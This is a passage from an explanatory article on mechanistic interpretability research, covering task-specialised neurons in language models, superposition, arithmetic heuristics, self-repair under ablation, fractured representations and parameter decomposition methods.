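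The networks specialised to some extent but didn't reuse their weights. In one test, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. After the researchers removed every weight that the mask had kept for a + b, a simple layered network got a + b right only 20% of the time but c + d 94% of the time. For a recurrent network, the figures were 2% and 100%, so both networks had evidently learned addition separately for each pair.

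Csordás and colleagues suggest that sending two sets of inputs to one shared adder is hard to learn because the same weights have to move the numbers and transform them. In their experiments, sharing depended more on whether two operations used the same input and output neurons than on whether the operations were alike. Language models receive every task as text and respond by predicting the next word, so two tasks might share neurons simply because their answers have a similar form.

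### 46 tasks in six language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialisation in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (mostly weights) in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are well behind the current best. None of them has built-in experts, so any division by task must come from training.

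The researchers used 46 tasks in four domains:

- **Language (8 tasks)**, such as choosing *is* or *are* to match the subject of a sentence.
- **Formal reasoning (20 tasks)**, which covers arithmetic, logic, and short problems in Python code.
- **Physical reasoning (9 tasks)**, such as deciding whether an object will float or sink.
- **Social reasoning (9 tasks)**, such as judging how someone feels after a classmate praises or shames them in public.

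They chose these domains because each seems to depend on a different network in the human brain. But neuroscientists haven't tested many of the specific tasks in a brain scanner, so the match with particular brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

Every problem came in two versions that differed in one detail and had different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with *are*, and "The key on the table" with *is*. The researchers kept only the problems that a model got right in both versions, and only the tasks on which it did so for at least 60% of the problems.

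To find the neurons that matter for a task, one could swap each neuron's activity between the two versions and see how the answer changes. But each of these models has between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons, even without counting the attention layers. Han and colleagues therefore used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all these swaps at once:

1. Run the model on both versions and record every neuron's activity just before the answer.
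2. Subtract each neuron's activity in the alternative version from its activity in the original.
3. Use gradients to calculate how much a small increase in the neuron's activity would strengthen the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3, and add up these products over all the problems in the task.
5. Keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores.

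Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to the preference for *are*. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3. A neuron whose activity differed just as much between the two nouns but had no effect on the verb would score zero. The method assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activity, so the estimates can be wrong when the change is large.

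The researchers then compared the lists of top neurons for every pair of tasks using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In each of the six models, the overlap within domains was 3.5 to 5.9 times as large as the overlap between them. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely reproduced the four domains. Language neurons are also common in the early layers, but most of the domains' neurons are in the same middle and late layers, so the domains aren't separate stages of processing.

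Since attribution patching only estimates a neuron's importance, Han and colleagues also ran an ablation test. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did another task, gave each neuron the activity it would have had in the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

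### How much the tasks share

A Jaccard index is lower than the share of neurons that two lists have in common. If two equally long lists share a fraction s of their neurons, the index is:

J = s / (2 − s), so s = 2J / (1 + J)

An index of 12.9% therefore means that the lists share about 23% of their neurons, and an index of 3.0% means about 6%. In the smallest model, each list has 1,311 neurons, so two tasks in the same domain share about 300 of them and two tasks in different domains about 76. (These figures are slightly too high, because converting an average index overstates the average share.)

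So even two tasks in the same domain differ in more than three-quarters of their top neurons. But two random lists of this length would share only one or two neurons, far fewer than the 76 shared across domains. This suggests that some neurons contribute to many kinds of task.

The separation also varies between domains. The shares in this table come from the same conversion:

| Domain | Top neurons shared with a task in the same domain | Top neurons shared with a task in another domain | Points lost on tasks in the same domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
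|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 18% | 2% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 25% | 6% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 23% | 9% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 16% | 6% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language is the most separate of the four, but two language tasks still share less than a fifth of their top neurons. This fits an earlier result from Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025). In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, they compared circuits for five tasks that test knowledge of language itself with circuits for five that use language for other purposes, and found no evidence of one region that serves all language tasks.

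Physical and social reasoning are less distinct. Ablating the top neurons for tasks in other domains lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the drop from ablating the top neurons for another social task. The differences in the ablation results for social reasoning could be due to chance, in either direction of measurement.

The amount of separation depends on how many neurons the researchers kept:

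| Neurons kept for each task | Shared within a domain | Shared between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 23% | 5% |
| Top 0.1% | 23% | 6% |
| Top 1% | 18% | 9% |
| Top 5% | 25% | 19% |

Specialisation is therefore concentrated in a small number of very influential neurons. Han and colleagues point out that longer lists share more neurons by chance, but chance would produce an overlap of only about 5% at the widest setting, well below the 19% observed between domains. Neurons that make smaller contributions are much more numerous and seem to be much less specialised. In one of the models, interfering with the top 5% of neurons lowered scores by 16.6 points in other domains, compared with 43.0 points in the same domain.

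The ablation figures don't only measure the loss of information, because giving a neuron its activity from the alternative version also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, the researchers instead set the same neurons to their average activity, which removes information without that push. The loss within a domain was then 8.0 points for formal reasoning and 6.2 for language, but only 1.8 for physical reasoning and 1.9 for social reasoning. Losses in other domains were about 0.6 points, so the neurons still mattered most in their own domain. But the model could evidently do nearly all its physical and social reasoning without the neurons that attribution patching ranked highest, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

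### Other explanations for the overlap

Tasks in the same domain have similar vocabulary, formats and kinds of answer. Han and colleagues used two controls to check whether these similarities could explain the result.

The researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions of a language problem right 77% of the time but did so on only 3% to 9% of the reasoning problems, where guessing would give 25%. It scored below chance because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between domains, but without the language tasks this ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely distinguishable from chance. The prompts and the method alone therefore do not produce the separation between kinds of reasoning.

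However, this control can't show what the specialised neurons in larger models do. GPT-2's output mostly didn't depend on the detail that changed between versions, so attribution patching had little to detect. A model that used the detail to produce the right kind of word might show separation even if it had no distinct mechanism for social or physical reasoning.

The other control measured how similar the prompts were in meaning and vocabulary. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by these similarities and compared the groups with the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap instead scored 0.78. The best of four measures of prompt similarity, which uses a separate network to represent the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39.

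Two tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. But this extra overlap was only 0.14 standard deviations with the sentence-based measure of similarity, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the three cruder measures. Similar meaning may therefore explain a good part, but not all, of the overlap within domains.

Li and Li (2026) raise a different problem in *Pre-carved Niches*, that some overlap exists before a model has learned anything. They trained a model with 410 million parameters from scratch and applied attribution patching at every step, starting at step 0, when the weights were still random. They kept the top 1% of neurons (983) for each of 14 language, physical and social tasks, which were based on those of Han and colleagues.

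At step 0, two nearly identical grammar tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons, whereas random lists would share about 1%. In both tasks, the model has to choose a singular or plural noun to follow a word such as *this* or *these*, but one uses regular plurals such as *boys* and the other uses irregular ones such as *axes*. A third version, which puts an adjective before the noun, shared less than 3% of its top neurons with either of the others.

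The position of the changed word may be the reason. In the two tasks that overlap, the last word before the answer differs between versions, so neurons in the first layer can respond to it directly. When an adjective separates the changed word from the answer, the last word is the same in both versions, and no neuron in the first layer got a score above zero. But the first layer kept its role when Li and Li inserted a random word instead of an adjective, and they leave the cause open.

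Training then greatly increased the overlap. In one run, the two similar tasks shared 13% to 16% of their top neurons for the first 17 steps. This share later rose to between 53% and 61% in two main jumps, the larger at step 80. The physical tasks, which the model didn't learn during this period, showed almost no lasting separation from the others. Li and Li conclude that overlap rises above its starting level only in domains the model is learning, which agrees with the GPT-2 control.

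Their step-0 result covers only one pair of very similar tasks, so it is a narrower challenge than the title suggests. It doesn't show that a random network already divides language from physical or social reasoning. It also can't explain the ablation results, because a random network has no abilities for ablation to remove. But it shows that some overlap can exist before learning starts. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation keeps different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another. That benefit can't explain how this early overlap arose.

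A better baseline would be the overlap in the same six models with random weights, which Han and colleagues don't report. Subtracting it would show how much training added in each domain. So far, the evidence on how the overlap forms comes from one preprint, which covers two runs of one small model and at most the first 165 steps of training.

The form of the answer also remains a possible explanation, because attribution patching measured activity just before the answer and the similarity controls compared the prompts, not the answers. All the arithmetic tasks end in numbers, so a neuron that helps produce numbers could appear on every arithmetic list whatever the calculation. In Li and Li's tests with artificial sentences, changing the answer word replaced about 85% of a task's top neurons, but they warn that the size of this effect doesn't carry over to the real tasks.

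Format probably doesn't fully explain the grouping. In seven of the physical tasks and three of the social ones, the model saw two solved examples before the question, yet the program that grouped tasks by overlap still largely separated physical from social reasoning. Formal reasoning also includes logic problems with answers such as *yes* and *no*. A stricter test would pose the same problem with several forms of answer and check whether the list of neurons stayed the same.

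### Splitting a network and testing the pieces

Overlap shows whether two tasks use the same neurons, but not whether a network still works when taken apart. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* with classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes. For each class, they copied the network and removed half of the copy's units (neurons or larger groups of weights), training a mask to choose which ones. Each reduced copy produced a score for its own class, and the class with the highest score was the combined answer.

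The researchers compared this answer with the original network's on the 20% of inputs where the original was least certain. These inputs lie near the boundaries between classes, where a small change is most likely to alter the answer. A network passed if it met three conditions:

- The components together disagreed with the original on at most 10% of these inputs.
- No two components had a Jaccard index above 50%.
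- Each component had lost at least 30% of the network's units.

BERT-small, a small language model, passed when sorting text into 14 categories. Its components disagreed with the original model on 5.2% of the uncertain inputs, and no two components overlapped by more than 36.3%. The same kind of model failed when sorting news articles into four topics, because its components disagreed with the original on 21.3% of the uncertain inputs. Two image classifiers of different designs also failed. Their components could match the original near the boundaries only if they shared nearly all their units.

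Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can largely be split in this way and vision models can't. One success and one failure on language are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the two language tasks differ in more than their number of classes.

The successful split also doesn't show that each class has its own machinery. Two randomly chosen halves of a network share about a quarter of its units and together cover about three-quarters, so their Jaccard index is about 33%. The most similar pair of components had an index of 36.3%, only slightly higher, with each component sharing about 53% of its units with the other. The network may have enough spare capacity for many different halves to perform the task.

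Not every component was reliable by itself, either. Near the boundaries, the component for one class disagreed with the original about 51% of the time, compared with about 7% for a typical class. The combined answer was still accurate because the other components could compensate. But a researcher who studied that one component to learn how the network recognises its class could easily be misled.

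### From a domain to a job

Knowing which domain a neuron serves can help predict the side effects of changing it. Interfering with the top neurons for a grammar task lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point on average, so a developer changing those neurons could reasonably expect the model to keep most of its arithmetic ability. In a single demonstration, Han and colleagues switched off a larger set of language neurons while a model explained how heat affects a rubber band. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they switched off physical-reasoning neurons instead, the model got the physics wrong but its grammar was fine.

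Using this kind of division to explain how the model reaches an answer is much harder. "Formal reasoning" includes adding numbers, judging syllogisms and following a loop in a Python program, and no useful description of a single job covers all three. The list for a single task still contains more than a thousand neurons, and a high score shows that a neuron affects the answer but not what it computes. The quotation-mark circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model is far more specific, because a person can check each of its steps.

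The ablation tests also do not show how the domains work together. The researchers interfered with the neurons for one task at a time, but predicting real text often requires several domains at once. As Han and colleagues note, predicting the end of a detective novel may require logic, an understanding of people's motives and some physics. Even for a simple sum such as 86 + 15, a researcher with the list of top neurons would have to find out which of them represent the digits, which carry the one, and whether the same neurons do this when the numbers are written as words.

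## Overlapping and duplicated mechanisms in trained networks

Researchers tracing how a trained network reaches an answer often find arrangements that an engineer would avoid. One neuron may serve several unrelated purposes, several rough methods may contribute to the same sum, and one component may cancel part of another's work. Organisms contain similar arrangements, but researchers can measure networks much more precisely than organisms, and in small cases they can work out why training produces them.

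### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or a person's name in a text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used very small networks to show how a network can store more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of the neurons' activity. With two neurons, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others.

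Suppose that two neurons have to store three features, A, B and C, each of which is either 0 or 1. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, an active feature adds these amounts to the two neurons:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the equations of the toy model:

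x = Wf and f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here f lists the features, W contains the numbers in the table, x is the activity of the two neurons, and f′ is the network's reconstruction of the features. The constants b are zero in this example. To reconstruct a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by that feature's number for that neuron in the table and adds the two products. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero.

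| Active features | Readouts of A, B and C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly. When two features are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely.

Sharing neurons works well if the features are rare. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared error from sharing is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If the network instead gave A and B a neuron each and ignored C, the average squared error would be p. When p is 1%, the errors are about 0.00015 and 0.01, so the error from sharing is about 66 times smaller. When p is 50%, they are 0.56 and 0.5, so ignoring C is better.

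Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. Many features of text are absent even more often, since most passages don't mention a given person or chemical.

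Superposition mixes jobs within a neuron. In the three-feature example, the first neuron contributes to every feature. Ablating the second neuron leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable, because whichever of the two is present, both then have a readout of 0.25. A rotation could undo the earlier mixture of a sum and a difference, but no rotation can give each of three features its own neuron when there are only two neurons.

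Larger networks have room for many more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour would carry over to real networks.

### Many partial methods for one sum

Besides using one neuron for several tasks (superposition), a network can spread one task over many neurons that each do it badly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, when they examined how four language models complete arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models had between 6 and 70 billion parameters and no special training in arithmetic.

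The researchers first looked for the parts of each model that mattered by replacing the activity of one layer or attention head at a time with its activity during a different sum, then measuring how far the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, the selected parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance when everything else was held at its average activity. Most of the computation took place in 16 middle and late layers, and about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of these layers were enough.

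These neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even, and pass this information to later layers. No single neuron can calculate the answer, but a few together can narrow it down. There are 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, and adding a rule that the answer ends in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178.

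Nikankin and colleagues used a program to sort the neurons by type of rule, comparing the sums that activated each neuron with the sums to which a rule should apply. The program matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one type. Ablating all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on sums to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model often still got the right answer because the other rules supported it. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers ablated neurons from several of the rules that applied to a sum.

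The collection of rules also explains some of the model's mistakes. Slightly more rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to the ones it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer less total support. Some neurons don't respond to every case their rule covers. For example, a neuron might respond to most sums whose first number is even, but not when that number is 226.

This mechanism can still largely be explained one component at a time, because most of the neurons have a job that a person can describe and their contributions to an answer's score roughly add up. The explanation is very long, with thousands of small rules instead of the short procedure that children learn at school. The researchers chose the types of rule themselves, so they may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise. The models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, and a model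 that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller set of parallel methods in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features, each active on few inputs and often easy to label. They then traced how these features affected each other and the answer on a particular prompt, and checked the result by changing the features in the original model.

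For 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and supports answers ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the answer. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes this second path as a rule that "around 40 + around 50 is around 92". Neither path is enough alone, but the number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

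The model reuses the last-digit feature in different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 should last about 39 minutes and end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the publication year, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

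The rest of the network can use such a result differently in different contexts, even though the addition itself stays the same. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 support the answer 9 by default, but they also feed later steps that multiply 9 by 3. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which of these effects prevails.

The model also combined methods when it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while another linked Dallas more directly to Austin. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the model's answer to Sacramento, showing that it used the two-step path.

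These examples were selected because the tracing worked. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their substitute features also reproduce the model's activity imperfectly, and the method doesn't explain why the attention layers draw information from some tokens rather than others.

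Arithmetic may look more unified if researchers analyse it using different components. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a generalised helix, a curve that advances as it turns. The researchers propose that the models add by combining turns, much like adding hours on a clock. If one turn of a helix covers ten numbers, the distance along it gives a number's size and the angle gives its last digit. The size and last-digit paths in Claude might use these two aspects of one representation. This is speculative, since the helix study examined other models, but two researchers could describe the same mechanism as a patchwork of rules or as one procedure.

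### Self-repair

Removing a component may do little damage, either because several methods support the same answer or because other components change what they do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers while a language model recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. It happened even in models trained without dropout, where no neurons had been disabled during training. They also found late layers that lower the score of whichever word currently scores highest.

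Ablation can therefore understate a component's role, for example when the network has a near-copy of the ablated neuron. Deleting genes can mislead geneticists in the same way, as with the newly duplicated ring gene in fungi.

Despite its name, self-repair can occur without a backup taking over the work of a removed component. Suppose a component adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron responds to that component by subtracting 4, for a net effect of 6. When a researcher removes the component, the later neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10, and the network seems to have repaired 4 points of damage.

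Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether this kind of counterweight explains self-repair. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers adjusted the signal of these core neurons to various strengths, λ, instead of simply removing the neurons. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it carries no information about truth, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured the contribution, E, of individual later components at each strength.

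A backup that switches on would contribute a steady amount until the signal fell far enough, and then contribute more. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line:

E = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes without the core neurons, and γ is its response to them. A negative γ means the component counteracts the core neurons whenever they are active, even without ablation.

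Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably to the strength of the core signal: 52 opposed the core and 16 acted in the same direction. The researchers fitted a line to each component's response at three signal strengths, then tested it at two strengths in between. The typical error was about 9% of the component's range. One neuron in Google's Gemma model lowered the correct verdict's margin by 2.1 points under normal conditions but raised it by 3.9 when the core signal was strongly reversed.

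These results make it likely that much apparent repair is the lifting of existing opposition. But they come from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights could be quite different for other tasks or components.

Some components may also be true backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them by removing the main components for a task and then checking which others have become more important. This method recovered the known backups in a well-studied circuit in GPT-2. However, Ahmad and colleagues found that all seven attention heads in the same circuit that fitted their equation were counterweights, so researchers still disagree about what these heads do.

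Both processes might operate together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving attention heads from a small model, one after another. During the removals, other heads gradually stopped suppressing the answer, and the net contribution of the backup heads grew.

Whatever the cause, researchers can't safely add up the effects of single ablations to explain how a network performs a task. Removing several components together, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does, helps to find the ones that cover for each other. Varying a signal's strength helps to find components that act as counterweights. Both methods are slower than removing one component at a time, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with network size.

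### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network that gives all the right answers can still be poorly organized inside. Kumar and colleagues argue that training a network directly towards a fixed objective generally produces this disorder, which they call a fractured entangled representation. The representation is fractured if separate mechanisms handle a single concept, and entangled if changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent.

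Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image came from a small network that received the position of a point and returned its colour. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked, and a program mutated the networks behind those images to make the next 15. The networks started with few neurons and connections and could gain more over the generations. Visitors did not have to aim for a particular picture, and one of the images they bred was a skull.

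Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a randomly initialized network of the same shape to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical. Because the only input is a position, the researchers could also draw every hidden neuron's activity as a picture and compare the two networks completely.

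In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some neurons correspond to the shape of the skull, the eyes or the mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct hidden patterns. The trained network has many more, and none of its 12 hidden layers seems to represent the two sides as symmetric, even though the two halves of the final picture match.

Changing a single weight also shows the difference. In the evolved network, changing some weights opens the mouth or makes one eye wink, and most changes leave a recognisable skull. In the trained network, such changes distort the picture and break its symmetry. Much the same is true of the networks for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem without affecting the fruit, whereas the trained network's weights tend to change the stem, fruit and colours together.

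A rotation could be hiding a tidy design in the trained network. Kumar and colleagues checked this by redrawing each layer's activity along its main directions of variation, and the patterns looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed the weights in random directions, which should give similar results however the network is rotated. The evolved skull again changed in sensible ways, while the trained one became distorted, as before.

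The comparison is striking, but it covers only three pictures and very small networks, and it relies mostly on looking at patterns instead of measuring modularity. It also doesn't show that evolution is better than gradient descent. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary program produced networks with more neurons and connections when it had to reproduce a Picbreeder image as a fixed target. The absence of a fixed target may therefore matter more than the method, as it did for Kashtan and Alon's logic circuits. People's taste probably helped too, since people tend to like symmetry and may have selected it early.

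Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters. The skull image's ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, and later changes built on that symmetry. But a language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may learn separate pieces of arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method to reuse.

An experiment by Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, fits this idea. They trained a small model to add six-digit numbers, copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model mostly on subtraction. The larger model reused the addition circuits for both operations. Gradient descent can evidently build on a good circuit that is already present, but this result doesn't show how often it finds one unaided.

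### Whether large models are fractured

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the extension to large language models is a hypothesis, but they point to uneven behaviour as a hint. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals, in all three attempts at each. They take this as clear evidence that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for the two sums. But a single adding mechanism could also fail if it received a less reliable signal from the names of birds.

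GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues say it might have learned a general method, or only enough separate methods to cover the common cases. It is hard to tell which from behaviour alone, as the skull example showed, so testing the hypothesis requires examining the models' internals.

One such test, on much smaller models, suggests the opposite. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that networks like GPT-2, trained to predict sequences generated by several independent processes, learned to track each process separately. In one case, with five processes of three states each, this requires activity in only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of the processes' states would require 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

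Ordinary next-word training can therefore separate independent factors, at least when the data consist of such factors. The network represents them as separate directions of activity, which need not correspond to separate neurons. The skull network's training did less to encourage separation, because it used one skull with one expression and included no example of the mouth opening while the eyes stayed the same.

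### The complex-systems objection

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) are more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they argue that years of this work have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave because it rests on a mistaken assumption. They compare it to predicting the weather by tracking every molecule of air, according to Glitchwire's *rethinking mechanistic interpretability in ai*. In a complex system such as a brain or an ecosystem, causes are spread widely, a part's effect depends on its context, and the whole has properties that no part has.

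Networks have some of these properties. A network's answer to the sum of 226 and −68 depends on thousands of neurons, and a counterweight neuron's contribution can change from harmful to helpful when another neuron's signal changes. But the analogy with weather counts only against explanations in terms of molecules. Meteorologists explain rain through fronts and areas of low pressure, which are larger-scale parts of the atmosphere. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post that makes a similar argument, concedes that coarse models of a complex system have a realistic chance of making robust predictions.

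Defenders of bottom-up explanation can also reply that networks look mixed because researchers study the wrong units. In the three-feature example, both neurons have several functions, but each direction of activity has only one. Someone who knows the directions can explain the network completely, including how it fails when two features are active. Claude's last-digit feature is a more realistic example because it has the same function in sums, tables and citations.

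Better units would remove much of the mixing within neurons, but they may not remove the other complications. Ahmad and colleagues found both neurons and directions that worked against the core signal. Redrawing the trained skull network along new directions hardly helped. If a model has two independent methods for one task, an accurate description has to include both, whatever units it uses.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a catalogue of neurons won't explain a large model, but their conclusion is too sweeping, because tracing has explained some behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues could predict that replacing a model's Texas features with California features would change its answer to Sacramento. But their features gave no satisfying account of roughly three-quarters of prompts. Explaining those may require better units, or the model's responses may depend on so many small interactions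 that no short explanation exists.

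## Explaining a network through components of its parameters

Directions of activity are often better units than neurons, but the weights produce that activity. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the weights themselves into components. Goodfire, a company that works on interpreting neural networks, led the project.

A network's weights form one long list of numbers, which we can write as a sum of other lists, called parameter components. A weight of 0.5 might get 0.3 from a component that helps to close brackets and 0.2 from one that helps to choose pronouns. Two components can therefore use the same neurons and still be separate mechanisms. If this is right, a network could be modular in its parameters even though its neurons look as if they mix several functions.

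### Splitting a matrix into pieces

The method approximates each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it responds to only one direction in its input, v, and its output always lies along one direction, u. Suppose v is (1, −1) and u is (2, 1). For the input (3, 1), the piece computes 3 − 1 = 2 and outputs twice u, or (4, 2). For the input (3, 3), it computes 3 − 3 = 0 and outputs (0, 0), although all four of its weights are nonzero. Many of a network's pieces could therefore be inactive on a given input even when all of its neurons are active.

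The method can split a matrix into more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it separate features in superposition. A leftover matrix holds whatever the pieces don't account for, so the pieces and the leftover always add up to the original weights.

A complete mechanism may need pieces from several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a program to group pieces into full components, but seldom used it because the individual pieces were usually understandable. Most of their results therefore describe individual pieces, each from one matrix.

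### Testing which pieces matter

A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs. For each token (a word or part of a word), it gives every piece an importance, g, between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, while 0 means that it can do without it. To check these predictions, the program multiplies each piece by:

m = g + (1 − g)·r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, one with an importance of 0.6 can drop to 60%, and one with an importance of 0 can disappear. The model should make nearly the same predictions whatever the values of r.

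There are too many combinations to try them all, so the program draws some values of r at random and searches for others that make the error as large as possible. This search, called the adversary, uses gradient descent in reverse.

Removing all the dispensable pieces at once would be easier, but it would be a much weaker test. Suppose one piece adds 10 points to an answer's score and another subtracts 10. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an explanation could wrongly leave them out. Removing only one moves the score by 10 points, so an explanation must include both to pass the stricter test.

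The strict test also rules out decompositions that invent new pieces for every token in the training data. On any one token, a matrix receives one vector and returns one vector, so a single rank-one piece is enough to reproduce its output. Such a decomposition could therefore appear to explain each prediction with one piece per matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar trick and point out that it would produce a giant lookup table, unrelated to how the model works. The decomposition fails the strict test because the test switches on pieces invented for other tokens, which add unwanted output.

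### What training rewards

Training adjusts the pieces and their importances together to reduce a weighted sum of five penalties:

| Penalty on | Weight | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in output under random ablations | 0.5 | Treating useful pieces as dispensable |
| Changes in output under adversarial ablations | 0.5 | Missing rare combinations of ablations that break the model |
| Total importance | 0.0002 | Using many pieces on every token |
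| Frequency of importance | 0.0001 | Packing unrelated jobs into one piece |
| Size of the leftover matrices | 10,000,000 | Hiding computation outside the pieces |

The weights differ so much because the penalties are on very different scales. The random ablations also keep training from stalling early on and from concentrating on the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones.

The program computes total importance by raising each importance to a power p and adding the results. It lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the total when p is 2, but about 0.16 when p is 0.4, so by the end there is strong pressure to reduce small importances to zero.

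The frequency penalty favours splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs into two pieces that do one each. If a piece's importances add up to s over a batch of text, its penalty is proportional to s·log₂(1 + s). Suppose each job occurs on 500 tokens, with an importance of 1 each time. Total importance is 1,000 with or without the split, but s·log₂(1 + s) is about 9,970 for the single piece and about 8,970 for the two pieces together.

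### Ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, far smaller than the models Han and colleagues studied. They decomposed 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, but not the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

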